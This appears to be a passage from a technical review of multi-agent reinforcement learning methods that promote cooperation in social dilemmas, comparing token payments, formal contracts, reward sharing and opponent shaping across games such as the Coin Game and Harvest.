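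This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways. One deviator is a quarter of the group in the Coin Game but only a twelfth in Harvest. Also, when someone takes a coin, its owner immediately loses 2 points, while picking an apple harms nobody at that moment, so apple picking should lead to fewer rejections. Limiting the range of communication in the Coin Game, or removing the limit in Harvest, would separate these explanations.

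The researchers scripted all the deviations, so the results show how much one deviating agent harms a group, but not whether an agent would learn to deviate. They also describe the group as a whole, so they don't show whether the deviating agent gained by deviating. The closest evidence on learned behaviour comes from the gifting experiments, where agents could stop paying and mostly did.

### Lost messages

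Honest agents can also fail to pay because a message goes missing. Phan and colleagues split the exchange into four steps: sending a token, receiving it, sending the reply and receiving the reply. Each step failed independently with a probability of 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80 per cent.

A penalty reaches an agent only if all four steps succeed. The last column below extends the one-step calculation to these failure rates:

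| Chance that a step fails | Exchanges that reach the end | What A gains by leaving C's coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 41% | −0.10 |
| 40% | 13% | −0.59 |
| 80% | 0.2% | −0.96 |

In the four-agent Coin Game, cooperation dropped at a failure rate of only 10 per cent, which fits the table. The results at higher rates do not fit. The MATE groups at least broke even on average at every rate, including 80 per cent, where only one exchange in 625 is completed, although by this calculation agents should learn to take each other's coins once a fifth of the steps fail. Either something other than penalties kept these agents cooperative, or messages failed less often in the code than described. At 80 per cent, LIO agents did worse than random ones but still better than naive learners.

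In Harvest, MATE's performance held up well at failure rates of up to 40 per cent. At 80 per cent it fell sharply, and the agents shared the apples less equally than random agents did. LIO's performance began to fall at lower rates. Phan and colleagues attribute this to LIO's global communication.

Harvest and the Coin Game may also depend on different kinds of message. In Harvest, tokens mainly compensate agents for holding back, and a token takes only two successful steps to arrive. An agent needs just one token per time step, since MATE counts only the largest. With five neighbours sending tokens and 40 per cent of steps failing, at least one token arrives 89 per cent of the time. The Coin Game depends more on a particular victim's rejection, which takes four successful steps and can't be replaced by another agent's message.

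### False reports under DRIVE

Agents have more to lie about under DRIVE because they exchange figures about their own rewards. Altmann and colleagues analysed several kinds of cheating theoretically but did not train agents that cheat.

With the standard payoffs, a lone defector under DRIVE ends up with −3 and its victim with 0. If the defector sends no request, or the victim does not answer it, no payment takes place, so the defector keeps 0 and the victim −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that a defector gains no lasting advantage by withholding requests because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but their own two-player table contradicts this. The defector keeps T, which is more than it could get by cooperating. It also gives up nothing by withholding requests, since DRIVE payments between two settled cooperators are zero anyway.

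A better defence is that the victim can send a request too. Once the victim expects −3, another −3 is no worse than expected, so the victim passes the test. If the defector answers that request truthfully, the rewards swap after all. To escape the penalty reliably, a defector would have to withhold both its requests and its answers.

An agent can gain even more by lying. Suppose two agents have settled on cooperation, with a reward of −1 each, and A sends a request. B's truthful answer is a difference of zero. If B answers −3 instead, A's shaped reward falls to −4, and B's rises to 2 because B subtracts the same figure from its own reward. The formula does not limit how large a false value B can report.

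Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false answers are a weakness but say that other payment methods are just as exposed. MATE, however, is less exposed, because after a false rejection the sender loses at most one token instead of gaining one, and the rejecting agent gains nothing.

In larger groups, one honest agent can be enough to penalise a defector that sends requests, because DRIVE counts only the most negative answer. For this to work against any defector, every agent needs at least one honest neighbour. Two honest agents are enough if all agents can communicate with each other, but in a ring of twelve where agents communicate only with those beside them, at least six must be honest. Counting only the most negative answer also gives a liar more power, since one sufficiently negative answer outweighs any number of truthful ones.

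No version of DRIVE can penalise an agent that always defects and takes no part in the exchange. Altmann and colleagues point out that this limitation applies to any method that relies on what agents report about themselves.

### Formal contracts

When payments are enforced, agents cannot back out after agreeing to them. In the formal contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and the others each accept or refuse. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game. If all accept, the environment applies the rule to their rewards for the rest of the episode. Agents can still take any action, but they cannot avoid the payment attached to it.

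A contract assigns transfers to every combination of state and actions. The transfers are budget-balanced, and the contract can also include a payment on signing.

In their example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, any agent that defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel:

| Payoff to the agent | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −1.5 |
| Agent defects | −1.5 | −2 |

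Cooperation is now the better choice in both columns. Both agents also want to sign, because each gets −1 with the contract and −2 without it. The payoffs are the same as with a balanced payment of 1.5, but the agents agree to the payment differently. In the compensation mechanism each player makes its own offer, whereas under the contract a single refusal cancels the whole deal, so an agent cannot refuse to pay and still expect to be paid for cooperating.

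Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes total reward if the agents can observe the full state of the game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts.

In the proof, the proposer can get at most the best possible total payoff minus what the other agents would get by refusing, because none of them will sign for less. It can reach this limit with a contract that prescribes the best joint behaviour, fines any deviation more than the deviation could earn, and sets signing payments that leave the others exactly as well off as if they had refused. The others are then indifferent between signing and refusing, but in equilibrium they must accept. If they refused, the proposer could get them to sign by offering each a tiny amount more, but a smaller amount would always be better, so it would have no best offer.

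In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total reward is −2, and the other agent gets −2 if it refuses the contract. The proposer can therefore demand a signing payment of 1, which leaves it with 0 and its partner with −2. The proposer would also get 0 by exploiting a cooperator, but here the partner does no worse than under mutual defection. The theorem ensures an efficient outcome but lets the proposer take all of the gain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers to make contracts fairer, though this may reduce total reward.

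The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The contract has to identify who deviated, from either the agents' actions or the next state, and the fines may have to be very large. The proof allows fines equal to the largest possible reward per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With rewards of up to 1 point and γ = 0.99, the fine for a single deviation would be 100 points.

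Only one agent may have the right to propose a contract. If the right passes from one agent to another, the first can use its contract to strengthen its position in the second negotiation. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example based on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents lock in one-sided defection, for a combined payoff of about −3 per round when −2 was possible.

Enforced payments also need an enforcement mechanism. Willis and colleagues list courts, smart contracts (blockchain programs that make agreed transfers automatically) and arrangements in which agents hand their decisions to programs that can inspect each other. A court or a smart contract can act only on what it can verify, so an agent that hides its actions can evade even an enforced payment.

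### Training agents to use contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents and ran each experiment five times. Training lasted one million steps in the two simplest games and ten million in the others. The agents did not write their own contracts. The researchers wrote one rule for each game, and the proposer chose the size of the payment:

| Game | Who pays | Size of payment |
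|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each defector pays the other agents | 0 to the number of agents |
| Public Goods | Each agent pays for what it fails to invest | 0 to 1.2 per unit |
| Harvest | An agent pays the others for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 |
| Cleanup | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays cars that stay behind it, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance | 0 to 100 per unit of distance |

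In the Public Goods game, each agent can invest up to one unit. The group gets back 1.2 for every unit invested, shared equally. With two agents, an investor gets back 0.6 of each unit and loses 0.4, so a payment above 0.4 makes investing worthwhile. The threshold rises to 0.7 with four agents and 0.85 with eight. The permitted range of payments covers all three thresholds.

Emergency Merge shows why agreements sometimes need payments. An ambulance loses 100 points for every step before it passes a merge in the road, while each car loses only 1. The group gains a lot if the cars wait, but the cars themselves lose points, so no car would agree to wait unless the ambulance paid it.

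In the simple games, ordinary training with contracts far outperformed both selfish agents and agents that could give each other reward. It performed less well in Cleanup with four and eight agents. Early in training, the agents have not yet learned how to behave under each contract, so the proposer can't accurately judge what each contract is worth and may settle on a bad one.

Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training in their method, MOCA, into two phases. In the first, the program imposes random contracts and the agents learn to play under each of them. In the second, it freezes this behaviour and trains the agents only to propose, accept and refuse contracts. Total reward in Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge matched or exceeded that of a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, which had enough room to avoid each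 other and did best without any intervention. A central controller has to choose among an enormous number of joint actions and often learns poorly, so agents that beat it may still fall short of the optimum.

The results in the larger versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are harder to interpret than they look, because the total reward can be almost the same whether all agents cooperate or all but one defect. If all n agents cooperate, each gets n. If some defect, every defector gets n + 1 and every cooperator gets 0. With four agents, full cooperation yields 16 points in total, while one cooperator and three defectors yield 15. With eight agents, full cooperation yields 64, while one cooperator and seven defectors yield 63.

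The contract does not rule out the second outcome. If the payment is more than 1 and less than n, one agent can cooperate and collect the defectors' payments while the defectors still gain from defecting. No agent can then do better by switching. Christoffersen and colleagues report that contracts reached the optimum in this game at all three group sizes, but a group with only one cooperator could also have a total close to the optimum, so cooperation rates would be needed to tell whether the whole group cooperated.

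These experiments come closer than MATE to showing that self-interested agents would pay. The agents learn from their own rewards whether to propose and accept contracts, and every payment costs the payer its full amount. But the design helps them. The researchers had already identified the harmful behaviour, so the agents had to find only one number. MOCA also replaces unanimous acceptance with the votes of two randomly chosen agents during the second phase. If seven agents each accepted half the time, a contract would pass less than 1 per cent of the time under unanimity and 25 per cent of the time with two votes.

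An agent built on a language model can read a contract's terms and change its next move without any change to its parameters, whereas a reinforcement learner first has to play under many contracts to learn what they are worth. If a language model cooperated under a contract, this would suggest that it understood the offer or that it tends to cooperate anyway, but it would be weak evidence of how tokens change what an agent learns.

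### Trading in actions

Contracts can also bind agents to particular actions. Hughes and colleagues used such contracts in their alliance game, where independent learners had not learned to exchange chips. Two players who bind themselves to an exchange each expect half a point instead of a third, so both have a reason to sign and neither has to pay the other.

Christoffersen and colleagues point out that this works only if everyone who signs benefits from the agreed actions themselves. In Cleanup, no agent would promise to clean the river without being paid. The designer would also have to program "cleaning the river" as a sequence of moves, whereas a payment for each piece of waste removed lets the agent learn how to remove it.

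An action market lets agents buy behaviour from each other. Phan and colleagues describe a version by Schmid and colleagues in which agents choose market actions alongside their ordinary moves, and a central market function transfers reward between buyers and sellers. Phan and colleagues object that the number of choices grows exponentially with the size of the group. In a group of twelve, an agent that can make or withhold an offer to each of the others must choose among 2,048 combinations of offers as well as choosing its move. The market also has no way to penalise agents.

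Schmid and colleagues have also proposed a market in shares of future reward. An agent that owns part of another's income has a reason not to harm that agent. But to trade sensibly, both sides have to estimate what the share will be worth. Willis and colleagues avoid the need for this estimate by having agents give shares away under a common agreement.

### Committing to share rewards

In reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its rewards and the others split the rest. Willis and colleagues propose an agreement in which the agents commit to this split once, before the game starts, and do not have to specify which actions deserve payment.

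In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and keeps s of it. Its partner loses 2, and the agent bears 1 − s of that loss. Cooperating is therefore better if

2(1 − s) > s,

which gives the limit of two thirds mentioned earlier.

Agents in larger groups have to share more of their rewards. Suppose that an agent still loses 1 point by cooperating and produces 2 points, now divided among all the others. By the formula of Willis and colleagues, each of the n agents can then keep at most 2/(n + 1) of its rewards, which is 40 per cent with four agents and about 15 per cent with twelve.

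Directing the shares to the right agents can avoid this increase. If each agent's cooperation helps only one other agent, and every agent shares only with the one that helps it, the limit stays at two thirds for a group of any size. This requires the agents to know who affects whom.

An agent may still have reasons not to sign. Willis and colleagues give the example of Chicken, where a player that expects its opponent to cooperate can defect and collect the higher payoff, so it has no reason to give away part of its reward. In a large group, an agent would also prefer to stay out if the others would share without it. Requiring everyone to sign would remove that option, as with formal contracts. Someone must also verify the agents' rewards, since an agent that under-reported its own would keep more than its share.

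Guo and colleagues measured how much sharing trained agents need. They varied the value of another agent's point to an agent, relative to a point of its own. This ratio is 0 when agents keep everything and 1 when they all learn from the group's total. The group's average returns in five of their nine games were:

| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
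| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The Coin Game result agrees with the payoffs. When an agent takes the other's coin, the victim loses three times what the taker gains, so an agent should leave the coin alone once the ratio exceeds one third, which in a two-agent game means keeping less than three quarters of its reward. The trained agents reached nearly the best return at a ratio of 0.5 (keeping two thirds) but not at 0.25 (keeping four fifths). Guo and colleagues tested no ratios between these two, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

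More sharing sometimes reduced earnings. In Clean Up, agents that learned from the group's total reward earned little more than half as much as those with a ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that when every agent receives the same reward, each one struggles to tell which of its actions helped, and can do well by letting others work. Keeping some of its own reward gives an agent a clearer signal.

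Gift Refinement, the game in which a token triples when an agent gives it away, needed the most sharing. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign of a particularly strong incentive to free-ride, but the agents may instead have had trouble learning from a small incentive to give. An agent that gives away a token loses 1 point, and its recipient can gain 3. At a ratio of 0.5, the giver already comes out ahead by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, even if it receives no tokens in return. This gain grows to 1.25 at a ratio of 0.75 and to 2 at a ratio of 1.

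*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses a stricter test, which starts with agents that have already learned to behave selfishly and gradually increases how much reward they share. If they start to cooperate, their cooperation probably does not depend on a lucky start. Training starts with a single agent and adds others one at a time. In Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the map of apples. As the group grows, each agent bears less of the harm from its own overharvesting.

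In one of the seven-agent games, the group's total reward averaged 208 when each agent kept 46 per cent of its own reward, 295 when it kept a third and 540 when it kept 29 per cent. Sharing more than that brought no further improvement. At 46 per cent, the standard deviation across the five runs was 231, larger than the average, so probably only some of the groups had begun to cooperate. Each selfish agent therefore had to give away about 70 per cent of its reward before the group reliably changed its behaviour.

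## Results in other games, and cooperation without payments

Most of the evidence for fixed tokens comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. Harvest is the main test outside them, and its results conflict. With twelve agents, Phan and colleagues found that MATE clearly outperformed the alternatives. In the experiments for MEDIATE, Altmann and colleagues found that agents using MATE earned less than agents that made no payments.

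### Conflicting results in Harvest

Phan and colleagues used the same map for groups of six and twelve agents and ran each method 20 times. With six agents, MATE, LIO, both versions of Gifting and naive learning were about equally efficient. With twelve agents, every method except MATE improved at first and then declined, as agents tagged each other to get the apples for themselves. With its temporal-difference test, MATE kept its gains and finished with the highest efficiency, equality and sustainability. With the reward-based test, it was the least efficient of the trained methods, and its agents shared the apples less equally than random agents did.

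Altmann and colleagues later got a similar result with twelve agents when they tested DRIVE. MATE and DRIVE agents harvested most sustainably, with MATE slightly ahead.

The results from the MEDIATE experiments, averaged over eight seeds, look very different:

| Method | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|
| MEDIATE-I | 1232 ± 17 |
| Gifting from a budget | 1232 ± 23 |
| Zero-sum Gifting | 1230 ± 20 |
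| Naive learning | 1220 ± 25 |
| MEDIATE-S | 1212 ± 20 |
| AutoMATE | 1204 ± 35 |
| LIO | 1192 ± 20 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 1177 ± 20 |

Less than 5 per cent separates the best method from the worst, and MEDIATE's lead over naive learning is well within the margins.

The most likely explanation for the flat results in Harvest is the number of agents. The preprint on MEDIATE does not give this number, but its results resemble those of Phan and colleagues with six agents. They describe their six-agent game as having no social pressure.

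The scores also suggest that apples were plentiful. The naive learners scored a total of 1,220 points over 250 steps, or 4.9 points per step, after a time penalty of 0.1 points per agent per step. Each agent therefore picked an apple on about nine steps out of ten if there were six agents, or on about half the steps if there were twelve. At either rate, they cannot have stripped the map early in the episode.

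The time penalty was ten times larger than the 0.01 that Phan and colleagues used, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Every agent receives the penalty on every step whatever it does, so the penalty lowers all scores without making any action more attractive than another. Because the penalties differ, the totals in the two papers are not comparable.

The time penalty may also have kept MEDIATE agents from paying each other much. MEDIATE multiplies each change in an agent's token by the size of the worst reward the agent has encountered, which in Harvest is the time penalty. The token therefore grows by only 0.01 when the agent's value estimate doubles. If the estimate rose a hundredfold in small steps, the token would go from its starting value of 0.1 to about 0.15. Large jumps in the estimate, which are likely while it is close to zero, would add more. Small payments would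 explain why MEDIATE agents scored about the same as naive learners. If that is the reason, MEDIATE beat MATE here mainly because it interfered less.

### Whether Harvest is a dilemma

In the MEDIATE results for Harvest, no method did appreciably better than naive learning, so there is no sign that selfish agents could have earned more. Researchers could test whether the game was a dilemma by training agents on the group's total reward in the same game and checking whether they earn more than selfish agents.

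Guo and colleagues made this comparison in their own versions of Harvest, and the results clearly show that these games are dilemmas. A common reward raised returns more than sixfold on the open map, as described earlier, and from 71 to 338 in a version with the apples in two separate rooms.

The three versions of Harvest differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Guo and colleagues took cooperators from the groups trained on a common reward and defectors from the groups trained selfishly, then mixed them in different proportions. In all three versions, an agent did better by defecting if some of the others defected, but better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. As in the Stag Hunt, agents had a reason to defect out of fear but not out of greed. On the open map, a single defector could badly hurt everyone, because it picked the last apple in a patch and nothing grew back. With two rooms,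 it took more than one defector to do severe damage.

In the DRIVE paper, Altmann and colleagues found both greed and fear in a two-agent version of Harvest. They measured average rewards per step of about 0.9 for T, 0.3 for R, 0.06 for P and −0.01 for S. A defector in this version also stuns its partner with the tagging beam, which probably explains much of the defector's high reward.

These four payoffs are in the right order for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the repeated game also requires two cooperators to earn more in total than a defector and its victim. Here the cooperators earn 0.6 per step between them, while the defector and its victim earn 0.89. Total reward is therefore highest when one agent stuns the other and harvests alone, which makes it a poor measure of cooperation in this version. In MATE's favour, it also had the highest equality with twelve agents, which it would not have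 had if a few agents had taken most of the apples.

The type of dilemma affects what payments have to do. In a game with fear but no greed, payments only have to get the agents to cooperate at the same time, because nobody then gains by defecting. In a game with greed, the incentive has to stay in place. Payments that work in one version of Harvest may therefore fail in another.

Results in the Coin Game also vary between implementations. In Guo and colleagues' version, an agent paired with a cooperator earned more by cooperating, whereas in Lerer and Peysakhovich's, defectors earned far more than cooperators against the same kind of partner. Guo and colleagues compared only two trained policies, so a more skilful defector might still have earned more than the cooperator.

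Even within one game, whether a method appears to help can depend on the learning algorithm. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared ordinary learners in Harvest with three methods meant to encourage cooperation. When five agents learned by proximal policy optimization, all four groups performed almost identically. With four agents and an older policy-gradient algorithm, A3C, the average total reward ranged from 476 to 686. The number of agents changed along with the algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

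### Quantum learners in three small games

Kölle and colleagues used the Stag Hunt and Chicken to test whether the token methods also work outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. Only their quantum Q-learners exchanged tokens or gifts.

The ranking from the Prisoner's Dilemma largely held in the Stag Hunt and Chicken. MATE with the temporal-difference test and both versions of MEDIATE came close to the best possible result in the Stag Hunt and earned high rewards in Chicken, with AutoMATE slightly behind them. MATE with the reward-based test stopped improving partway through training in the Stag Hunt and did moderately well in Chicken. Zero-sum Gifting failed in all three games. Gifting from a budget was partly successful in the Stag Hunt and improved late in Chicken.

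The success in the Stag Hunt is notable because the token was probably too small to make hunting dominant. Suppose the payoffs were those of Wang and colleagues' low-risk version. Agents that act at random earn 0.5 on average. If they expect that much, a token of 1 changes the payoffs as follows:

| Outcome | Without tokens | With a token of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt | 2 | 4 |
| Only the agent hunts | −2 | −1 |
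| Only the agent forages | 1 | 0 |
| Both forage | 1 | 3 |

Two foragers also reward each other, because a payoff of 1 is more than they expected, so mutual foraging remains an equilibrium. But an agent now does better to hunt if its partner hunts more than half the time. Before, the partner had to hunt more than three quarters of the time. Agents that start out undecided are much closer to the lower threshold.

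The study also tested agents that learn to send each other two-bit messages with no reward attached. These agents did little better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than agents that could not communicate. They were partly successful in the Stag Hunt, and in Chicken one agent exploited the other almost completely. Communication alone can help agents coordinate when their interests mostly align, but it does not remove their incentive to defect.

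All of this evidence comes from two-player games with two moves. Kölle and colleagues also used Harvest, but only to compare quantum circuits with an ordinary neural network. They didn't include tokens or gifts in that comparison, so the study cannot show whether tokens would help quantum learners in a larger game. The quantum learners did worse than the ordinary network and, for much of the training, worse than random play.

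### Cooperation by anticipating what the other agent learns

Agents can also learn to cooperate without side payments. In opponent-shaping methods such as LOLA, agents anticipate their effect on what their partners learn.

A simplified calculation with the standard payoffs shows how this works. As in Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis, the agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected, and r = p − q measures its reciprocity. The partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds and learns naively. Cooperating more costs the partner 1 and brings back 2r, so its next update changes y by

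δ(2r − 1)

where δ is the step size. A naive agent ignores this formula. It notices only that cooperating costs it a point, so it lowers both p and q. A LOLA agent also counts the effect on its partner's update. Each unit of y is worth 2 − r to the agent, because it gains 2 when its partner cooperates but then cooperates more itself. The two kinds of learner therefore change their policies in proportion to the following amounts:

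| | Naive learner | LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Change in p | −y | 2δ(2 − r) − y |
| Change in q | −(1 − y) | −2δ(2 − r) − (1 − y) |

Let p, q and y all start at 0.5, with δ = 0.25. The naive learner lowers p and q at the same rate, so it never starts to reciprocate. The LOLA learner raises p and lowers q because 2δ(2 − r) is 1, which exceeds y. Its reciprocity, r, grows, and once r exceeds 0.5, its partner gains by cooperating more.

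The incentive to cooperate comes from the agent's later moves, so it requires no reward from outside the game. It does require the agent to remember its partner's last move and react to it. Without that memory, the agent could not change its partner's incentive to defect, and LOLA would reduce to naive learning.

Like LIO, LOLA is limited by looking only one update ahead. When an agent reciprocates fully (r = 1), the change in p becomes 2δ − y, the same expression that governs the payments in Sun and colleagues' analysis. By this calculation, stable mutual cooperation also requires a step size of at least one half.

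Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents learned a strategy like tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and also cooperated in the Coin Game. However, LOLA may update two neural networks differently even when they behave identically, because their parameters differ. *Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced POLA to address this weakness. POLA limits how much the agent's behaviour changes in each update, which makes cooperation more reliable.

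Agents trained with tokens often cannot respond immediately to a defector, as an agent that has learned to reciprocate can. Kölle and colleagues checked what their trained agents would do after every possible outcome of the previous round, and MATE agents with the temporal-difference test almost always cooperated. A partner that always defected could therefore hold such an agent to −3 per round until further training changed its policy. In Phan and colleagues' Coin Game, the tokens penalise exploitation during training, but the trained agents cannot retaliate. They use only their latest observation and do not observe the tokens, so they have no record of which agents have taken their coins.

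### Newer methods and what they require

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tries to get the benefits of opponent shaping from simpler calculations. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent does on average. An agent that has been doing better than expected in an episode becomes more likely to choose actions that benefit its partner, and one that has been doing worse becomes less likely to. This produces reciprocity without calculating the partner's next learning update. The method has worked in the Coin Game and in a version of Harvest, but the agent still has to estimate each action's advantage for its partner.

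*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) shows that agents can learn to cooperate without an explicit model of their partner's learning. The agents are sequence models, which can use everything that has happened so far in an episode. They train against varied partners, so they have to work out whom they are facing and adapt during the episode. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, because a partner can steer how they adapt. When two such agents meet, each learns to steer the other, and this mutual pressure leads them to cooperate.

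The approaches depend on different things:

| Approach | What the agents need | What rewards cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | A way to pay each other, a common rule and a suitable token | Extra reward during training |
| Opponent shaping | A model of the partner's interests or learning | The partner's behaviour after it has learned |
| Inference during an episode | Memory and varied training partners | The partner's response later in the episode |

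Phan and colleagues object that opponent shaping requires agents to know each other's goals and past observations. It can also require second-order derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks. MATE doesn't require this knowledge or second-order derivatives.

But MATE relies on all agents valuing rewards on the same scale, as Phan and colleagues point out. If one agent valued a coin at 1 point and another at 10, the same token would be a strong incentive for the first and a weak one for the second, so the agents would need a way to convert between their scales. The agents must also exchange tokens and replies within a single time step. If messages arrived late, an agent might need extra memory to connect a token with the behaviour that earned it.

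Training agents with varied partners avoids the need for a payment system, but the designer still has to choose the partners, just as they would choose the size of a token. An agent trained only with partners that respond to reciprocity may behave differently with one that does not.

### Comparisons that use copied scores

In the Coin Game with two agents, MATE and DRIVE had higher own-coin rates than LOLA and POLA. This is weak evidence that payments work better than opponent shaping, because Phan and colleagues and Altmann and colleagues copied the LOLA and POLA scores from the original papers instead of running those methods, which take a lot of computation.

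The copied scores come from agents with different networks, training lengths and settings. Phan and colleagues adopted the rules that Foerster and colleagues had used, which removes some differences, but the training still differs. The own-coin rate is the safer measure because efficiency also depends on the size of the board and the number of steps. A large gap in the own-coin rate is therefore some evidence for MATE and DRIVE, but a small gap could come from the set-up.

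The comparison also covers only two-player games. Neither paper reports scores for LOLA or POLA in the four-agent Coin Game or in Harvest, so the success of tokens in larger groups is not evidence of how opponent shaping would have performed there.

The copied scores are least informative in the tests that change the size of the rewards. Altmann and colleagues show the same LOLA and POLA results under every schedule, arguing that these changes don't affect agents that rescale their returns. Their proof covers the ordinary policy gradient, which lacks LOLA's extra term.

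In the simplified calculation, if every reward is multiplied by c, the immediate loss from cooperating is also multiplied by c. The partner's expected update and the value of each change in the partner's behaviour both scale by c, so the shaping term scales by c². Relative to the immediate loss, shaping therefore has ten times as much influence when rewards are ten times larger, and a tenth as much when they are ten times smaller. Rescaling could prevent this if the agent also applied it when predicting its partner's update. Testing this would require training LOLA and POLA under the changing rewards.
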